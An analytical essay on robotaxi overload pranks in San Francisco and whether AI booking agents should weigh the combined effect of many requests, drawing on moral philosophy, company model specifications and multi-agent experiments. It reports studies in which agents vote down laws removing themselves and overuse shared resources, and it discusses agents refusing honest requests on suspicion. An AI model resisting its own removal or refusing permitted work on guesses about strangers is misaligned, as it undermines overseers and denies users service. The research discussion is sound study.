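The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. The gridlock near the Golden Gate Bridge happened three days later. Afterwards, Mayor Daniel Lurie told the state that its rules did not adequately cover major incidents, whether planned or not. ABC7 San Francisco reports that Lurie asked for more openness before, during and after major events, and for proof that driverless fleets can handle large incidents. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told the station that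 keeping the cars away from big events might work briefly but not in the long term, because hospital technicians and night-shift janitors still need to travel.

On 28 July, Kevin Mullin, a member of Congress from the area south of San Francisco, proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders, driving through crime scenes or backing up junctions (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). Lurie supports the bill, which would cover all driverless cars, not only Waymo's (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

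As officials and lawyers have described them, these measures address what the cars do, whatever the cause, and none specifically targets people who deliberately overload a fleet. If pranksters filled a street with robotaxis, emergency officials might be able to clear it and police could cite the company for traffic violations, but the pranksters would face no penalty under these rules. The duty falls on the company, which is best able to act quickly because it can limit how many cars it sends to one street, but the company could also end up paying for somebody else's prank.

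Hong points to UN Regulation No. 155, which requires carmakers in many countries to maintain a certified system for managing cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. Such rules might not cover a prank that involved no tampering.

Lurie's request for proof that fleets can handle large incidents comes closest to covering deliberate overload. A company that could cope with a fireworks crowd would be better prepared for fifty pranksters. But a test based on real passengers would not show how the fleet responds to a crowd that never gets into the cars.

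## Whether agents should reason about what many requests add up to

Courts judge the person who organised a flood of requests, and regulators hold the company that received it accountable. Neither deals with the AI agents that increasingly send and receive the requests, though an agent could in principle decline to take part.

An agent that receives a request could ask whether the request is part of a coordinated set, but the answer depends on facts about other people, most of whom the agent will never deal with. An agent about to send a request could instead ask what would happen if many others sent the same one. It can consider this without knowing anyone's motives, but it needs some idea of how many others there are and how much load the service can handle.

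An agent can consider whether the requests it receives are coordinated and whether many agents acting on such requests would cause harm, and the answers can differ. When a concert ends, nobody has coordinated the bookings, yet thousands of agents booking in the same second could overload a service. A coordinated prank in an almost empty city at four in the morning may harm nobody. A personal assistant faces both questions because it receives an instruction from its user and then sends a booking to a ride company.

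### Small acts and large totals

Asking "What if everybody did that?" is a moral test that philosophers call universalization. Its best-known version comes from Immanuel Kant. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who reasons, "I should take as many fish as I can." If everyone fishing the same waters follows that rule, the fish soon run out. The paper cites research in moral psychology which found that people use this test to judge behaviour in social dilemmas, where what benefits each person harms the group.

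The answer to "what if everyone did this?" depends heavily on how one describes the act. There is nothing wrong with ordering a car home after a concert, even though the street would jam if everybody in the city ordered a car from it at 11 pm. The description has to include the reason for the act and how many people are likely to share that reason. Few people at any moment have a reason to leave that street by car, and those who do can queue. Ordering cars for fun and never boarding them, however, would ruin any ride service if the practice caught on.

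Someone who accepts that the total is harmful may still say that one more request makes no difference. The philosopher Derek Parfit tested this excuse with a story about a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that raises every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice. Together they cause agony, but each can truthfully say that no victim would have felt the difference if he hadn't pressed his button. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody noticeably by itself.

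A false booking can work like the button. Suppose it adds two seconds to the wait of each of 300 passengers. None of them will notice, but fifty such bookings add 100 seconds to each passenger's wait. Even a single booking does some harm, since two seconds for each of 300 people adds up to ten minutes of waiting.

Parfit's torturers know what the others are doing, but an agent that receives an ordinary instruction to book a car does not. The story is therefore a better argument against an agent that knowingly joins an attack than against one from which the organiser has hidden it.

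A different reply to the excuse is that many harms have a threshold, and one act may be the one that crosses it. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, use a game in which this is easy to calculate. Each player either keeps one point or gives it up to prevent a disaster. If at least half the players give, everyone receives two points. With 64 players, one player's gift matters only if exactly 31 of the other 63 give. If each of them gives with probability one half, the chance of that is

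C(63, 31) / 2⁶³ ≈ 0.10

where C(63, 31) is the number of ways to choose 31 players out of 63. Crossing the threshold is worth 128 points to the group, so the gift is worth almost 13 points on average and costs one. The giver's own expected return is only 0.2 points. A selfish player therefore keeps the point, while one who counts everybody's gain gives it up.

If each of the others instead gives with probability 0.9, the group will almost certainly pass the threshold anyway, so the gift is wasted. An agent that universalizes would give in both cases, because disaster follows if nobody gives. Under the threshold argument, an agent should give only in the first case, but it can't tell which case it is in unless it knows how the others will behave. Ride fleets have this kind of threshold when idle cars run low, but the customer's agent rarely knows how many are left.

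### Leave it to the platform

One answer to both questions is that agents should not try to work out what many requests add up to. A personal agent sees one user, one instruction and perhaps some earlier conversations. A ride company sees every open booking, the number of free cars and whether passengers are boarding. It can cap the number of cars at one kerb without judging anyone's motives, and the cap works equally well on bookings made by hand.

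An agent that refused a valid request because it might be part of a coordinated attack would be acting on a guess about strangers. Innocent crowds vastly outnumber attacks, so most of the people it refused would be honest. In many attacks, the agent would also have no evidence of one. For example, the prompt that Anthropic published from the distillation campaigns asked for expert data analysis, which was an ordinary request in any one conversation.

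Scale also makes a model's mistakes worse than a person's. A clerk with an unfounded suspicion turns away one customer, who can try another clerk. If millions of people use agents built on the same model, the same suspicion turns away everyone who makes a similar request, and the next agent they try may run on that model too. This would especially hurt political campaigns, because supporters send similar messages at the same time. Courts have disagreed about when such a campaign becomes unlawful, so a model that refused as soon as it recognized one would deny protesters help before any court had considered their case.

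OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, comes close to this position. The October 2025 edition tells models to assume that users mean well and never to refuse a request unless the "chain of command" requires it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that this chain ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users to settle which one applies when they conflict. The *Model Spec* also forbids models to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality. OpenAI handles enforcement itself by automatically monitoring for breaches of its usage policies and, after human review, referring the most dangerous cases to the police.

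OpenAI does use the combined effect of many responses as an argument in the document, but in favour of helping. It warns models against avoiding topics in a way that, "if repeated at scale", could shut some viewpoints out of public life. The harm would come from millions of refusals that are each harmless alone.

Another passage in the *Model Spec* gives some support to the opposite view. OpenAI asks models to prefer approaches that are "minimally disruptive" to the user and to people who are not users. Read broadly, that would include strangers waiting for a car. But the passage is about how an agent carries out a task, and it does not permit the agent to reject the task because of what other agents may be doing. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026. The summary in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions no change to these points, although it refers to some small edits without listing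 them.

The argument for leaving everything to the platform is weaker where the platform has few defences, as at Rafters restaurant or on the small websites that crawlers overload. It also doesn't account for what the user has said about the plan, the one thing an agent may know that the platform does not.

### Choose a policy for everyone who might ask

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of the values and conduct it wants from its model, asks Claude to imagine the same message arriving from 1,000 different users. Because so many people write to Claude, its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". Claude should therefore look for the response that works best across everyone who might plausibly send that message.

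Anthropic's example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most of the 1,000 imagined senders are curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so a refusal would insult them while barely hindering the few who mean harm. Claude should be more hesitant if the request is for step-by-step instructions to make the gas, because that wording suggests a worse purpose. Claude should decline some very dangerous tasks even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, but it can help with others even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little harm with the answer.

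The reasoning fits into one line. If q is the share of senders who would misuse the help, b the benefit to each honest sender and h the harm from each misuse, helping is better when

(1 − q) × b > q × h

Suppose an honest passenger gains $10 from a ride beyond the fare, and a false booking wastes $20 of a car's time. Agents should keep booking rides unless more than a third of the people who send the same booking instruction are lying. If a different request still had a benefit of $10 but one misuse could do $10 million of damage, helping would be worthwhile only if fewer than about one sender in a million would misuse the help.

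Imagining 1,000 users sending the same message handles mixed motives better than guessing one stranger's intent, and it makes explicit what honest people lose when they are refused. It handles coordination less well because it adds up harms separately, as if each misuse did the same damage whatever the others did. Fifty false bookings spread over a year and a whole city do almost no harm, while fifty on one street at dusk can fill it with empty cars. The share of dishonest senders could be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the agent would have to know how many people are sending the message now, which it cannot learn by imagining 1,000 users.

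Anthropic suggests that thinking in terms of policies can also help when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. This is most plausible when the pieces come from one user in one conversation. If they come from hundreds of accounts, each copy of Claude sees only one piece.

Anthropic writes that Claude is not the only safeguard and need not act as the last line of defence. It also says that the company can see patterns across many conversations that no single one reveals, and gives this as a reason for Claude to follow Anthropic's more specific guidelines. In practice, Anthropic shares much of OpenAI's view that the company should look for what many requests add up to. The two differ more on what the model should do with the information in front of it. Anthropic has Claude use its own judgement to weigh harm to third parties, while OpenAI gives its models less room to refuse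 on grounds outside the chain of command.

Neither document guarantees how a model will act. In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the *Model Spec* 87% of the time, compared with 72% for the older GPT-4o.

### Report what you know and obey the total

A third answer combines information from the customer's agent, which may have the user's reason for wanting the car, and the dispatcher, which has a count of the other people who want one. The agent could send the dispatcher a limited signal, such as whether the user intends to ride, and then follow the dispatcher's decision. If told to wait, the agent would do so rather than try again through another account.

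This leaves the decision to the party that can see the total, which can apply one rule to everybody, keep a record of it and reverse it if it proves wrong. An agent that quietly refuses leaves the ride company no such record. The arrangement also suits the speed at which agents work. Willis and colleagues describe many assistants that share a rate-limited API and make decisions too fast for their users to approve each one. They conclude that people have to supervise the policy instead. For example, a user might allow an agent to wait up to 15 minutes when a service is busy.

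Obeying and reporting raise different objections, so someone could support one but not the other. An agent can respect a queue without revealing anything about its user, but if it tells a company what its user said in private, it is an informant, and people who expect that will either stop using it or stop telling it the truth. OpenAI's ban on models acting as enforcers explicitly covers whistleblowing. Reports can also be faked, so a competitor could use Sybil accounts to get an honest crowd treated as pranksters.

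The ride company could avoid some of this by asking every customer a neutral question, such as whether a passenger is ready to board. The agent could then answer truthfully or not book, and the user would know in advance what the agent will disclose. But a user who wants to deceive the company can hide the plan from the agent.

### What models do with a shared resource

The choice among these answers depends partly on how well models reason about totals. The best-known test is GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues. In its fishing version, five agents running the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month the agents privately choose how much to catch and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. When the lake is full, the agents can take 50 tons a month, or ten each, without shrinking the stock. If the stock falls below five tons,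 the fishery collapses permanently.

Most of the models available at the time exhausted the resource within two months. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for the full 12 months in 53% of runs. To prompt universalization, Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. On average, the resource lasted four months longer.

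The sentence contained the safe limit, which weakens the result as evidence for moral reasoning. In separate tests, models that were better at working out that limit also tended to survive longer, so the sentence may have helped mainly because the models no longer had to calculate it. A real agent that considers what would happen if everybody booked a car doesn't know the safe limit unless the ride company provides it.

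Among the models that sometimes succeeded, agents overused the resource by 22% more when they could not communicate. Customers' agents normally cannot communicate with each other before they book.

Newer models do better without special help, at least when there is enough for everyone. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a modified fishery with eight models from four companies. The fishery lasted all 12 rounds with at least one agent left in 72.5% of runs, and in 85% when the agents could write laws and vote on them. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2024 because the rules were different. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round and the lake could supply ten, so agents that took only what they needed were safe. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to reason about each other's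 roles, gives an example from the original fishery in which all five agents take exactly ten tons without anyone suggesting it.

The agents did much worse when Rehm shrank the lake until it could not feed all five of them. The fishery lasted in only 20% of runs without laws and 25% with them. The agents often knew that removing a member would let the rest survive, and they drafted laws to do it, but then voted them down. In a controlled test, agents approved one such law 8% of the time when a preview named the member it would remove, and 55% when the removal was due later and the preview showed no effect. Changing one sentence in the prompt raised agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%.

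That sensitivity is a problem for anybody who wants agents to weigh the good of the group. The organiser of a stunt chooses how to describe it to the agents, and a well-chosen sentence might change their decision. Rehm's agents were deciding whom to sacrifice, which is very different from booking a taxi, so the effect may not be the same size for ride requests.

Models can also be more generous than people in a public-goods game, where players decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. People typically give less as the game goes on. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), seven of 11 models gave more at the end than at the start, and only one gave less. Letting the agents pay to punish each other did not help. Contributions fell furthest among the models that spent the most on punishment, which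 is a reason to be wary of agents that police one another.

Some of the restraint looks like long-term self-interest. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) quotes agents that limited what they took from a shared pool to protect their later income. In the final month, one reasoned that it no longer needed to think about sustainability. An agent making a one-off booking is in a similar position, because it gains nothing from the service running well tomorrow.

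Competition between agents could also weaken restraint. Willis and colleagues asked three of the cheaper current models to write strategies for users who wanted either selfish or public-spirited behaviour. They then simulated 512 users who copied the choices of higher earners. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everybody ended up worse off. Their version of the public-goods game shows why. Each point put in the pot doubles and is shared equally among the players, so a contributor gets back half a point in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Everyone would have two points if all contributed and only one if nobody did, but each player always earns more by keeping their own point.

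A booking agent that waited while its rivals did not would face the same pressure, because its users would get fewer cars and might switch to another agent. A limit that the ride company enforces on everyone removes that disadvantage, so even people who want agents to show restraint have a reason to want the limit too.

### When every agent thinks about the others

Considering other people's behaviour can also backfire. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave 50 agents a daily choice between two identical roads. The more agents took a road, the slower it became. If p is the share on one of the roads, the average journey in minutes is

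60 + 160 × (p − ½)²

The average is 60 minutes if the agents split evenly across the roads and 100 if they all take the same one. All the agents were instructed to consider how others might react to the same information.

Journeys averaged 64 minutes with GPT-5.4 mini when a daily message named the road that had been emptier the day before. Ezaki and colleagues then added a warning that many drivers would see the message and might crowd onto that road. Nearly all the agents avoided it, day after day, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a single agent could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching. Hardly any did, presumably because most reasoned that the others would switch.

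The warning added about three minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5 and five with Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 mini did better when it could reason at length before choosing, but agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna at its default reasoning setting crowded onto one road even without the warning. More reasoning about other agents therefore doesn't reliably prevent crowding. Groups of 20 people given the same warning averaged about 62 minutes, perhaps because some habitually followed the tip and others habitually avoided it.

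Asking "What if everybody did that?" doesn't help an agent that considers only taking the emptier road or avoiding it, because either choice is bad if everybody makes it. Choosing by coin toss passes the test. If all 50 agents do so, the average of (p − ½)² is 1 / (4 × 50), and the average journey is 60.8 minutes, almost as good as a perfect split.

This is where universalization seems most useful to agents that send honest requests. An agent that considers what would happen if thousands of others booked at the same moment has a reason to add a random delay, even if its developer did not build one in.

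Central coordination can work too. In groups of 20 agents, journeys averaged 71 minutes when all the agents received plain traffic figures and 95 minutes when all received the tip with the warning. The average was 65 minutes when five received the warning and the other 15 received the figures. A coordinator who sees the whole road can divide the drivers by giving them different information, but choosing which drivers to mislead, or merely discourage, would raise questions of fairness on a real road.

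Fairness was already a problem in mixed groups. When 15 agents shared the roads with five people, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. The people's journeys averaged 44 minutes and the agents' averaged 80. If the agents had been working for clients, their caution would have made the clients' journeys take nearly twice as long as the five people's.

### One kerb at three levels of information

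If agents did the booking in the San Francisco prank, much would depend on what each party knew. The organiser's instructions in the first two rows of this table could differ only by one added sentence about the plan.

| What the agent knows | Leave it to the platform | Choose a policy for all senders | Report and obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user wants a car to a dead-end street | Book | Book | Book, and accept a wait |
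| The same, and the user says that fifty people are doing it and nobody will ride | Book, and let the company's fee and limit deal with it | Decline | Disclose that nobody will ride, or decline |
| A dispatcher sees thirty bookings for one kerb | Limit the cars | Limit the cars | Limit the cars, and take any reports into account |

All three answers agree in the simplest case. Almost everyone who asks for a car to a quiet street just wants a ride, and an agent that demanded an explanation would annoy them for no benefit. The agent has no sign that fifty other people are making the same request.

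The answers differ once the user describes the stunt. Somebody who leaves everything to the platform can point out that the prank is legal as far as anyone has established, that the company charges a no-show fee, and that it can stop the cars itself. But the agent now has information that the company lacks. If 1,000 people sent this message, nearly all of them would mean it, and they would gain only a joke. In Anthropic's example of stated intent, Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but should refuse if the user adds that it is for killing a sister. An empty taxi does far less harm, so the agent would only need to decline the booking, without lecturing the user or reporting them to anyone. Under the *Model Spec*, the instruction to avoid disrupting other people favours at least a warning, while the instruction not to refuse without a rule favours booking.

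The agent hardly needs to think about totals to decline, however. A booking for a car that nobody will board misleads the company and ties up a car even without the other 49, though they make it worse. If the user had said that fifty friends needed rides home from a rally, the bookings would be just as coordinated, but the agent should make its booking. An agent that treated coordination as the warning sign would book for a prankster who didn't mention it and refuse an honest group that did.

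The dispatcher is in the opposite position. It can see thirty bookings but not what anybody said. If one such burst in 100 were a prank, refusing them all would turn away 2,970 genuine bookings for every 30 false ones. A cap on cars at the kerb would only delay the genuine customers. All three answers support the cap, since it protects the service, is a suitable response to anyone who might have caused the burst, and works without reports.

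Reports could still make the dispatcher's information much better. Suppose that in half of all pranks at least one agent discloses that nobody will ride, and that this happens in only one innocent burst in 1,000. A burst with a report is then a prank with probability

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83

If false reports are easy to make and turn up in one innocent burst in 20, the probability drops to about 9%, and the report is of little use. Whether agents should report therefore depends on whether the company can trust the ones that do, which again depends on how hard it is to create accounts. Even at 83%, about one reported crowd in six would be honest, so the company would do better to send one car and see whether anybody gets in than to cancel all thirty bookings.
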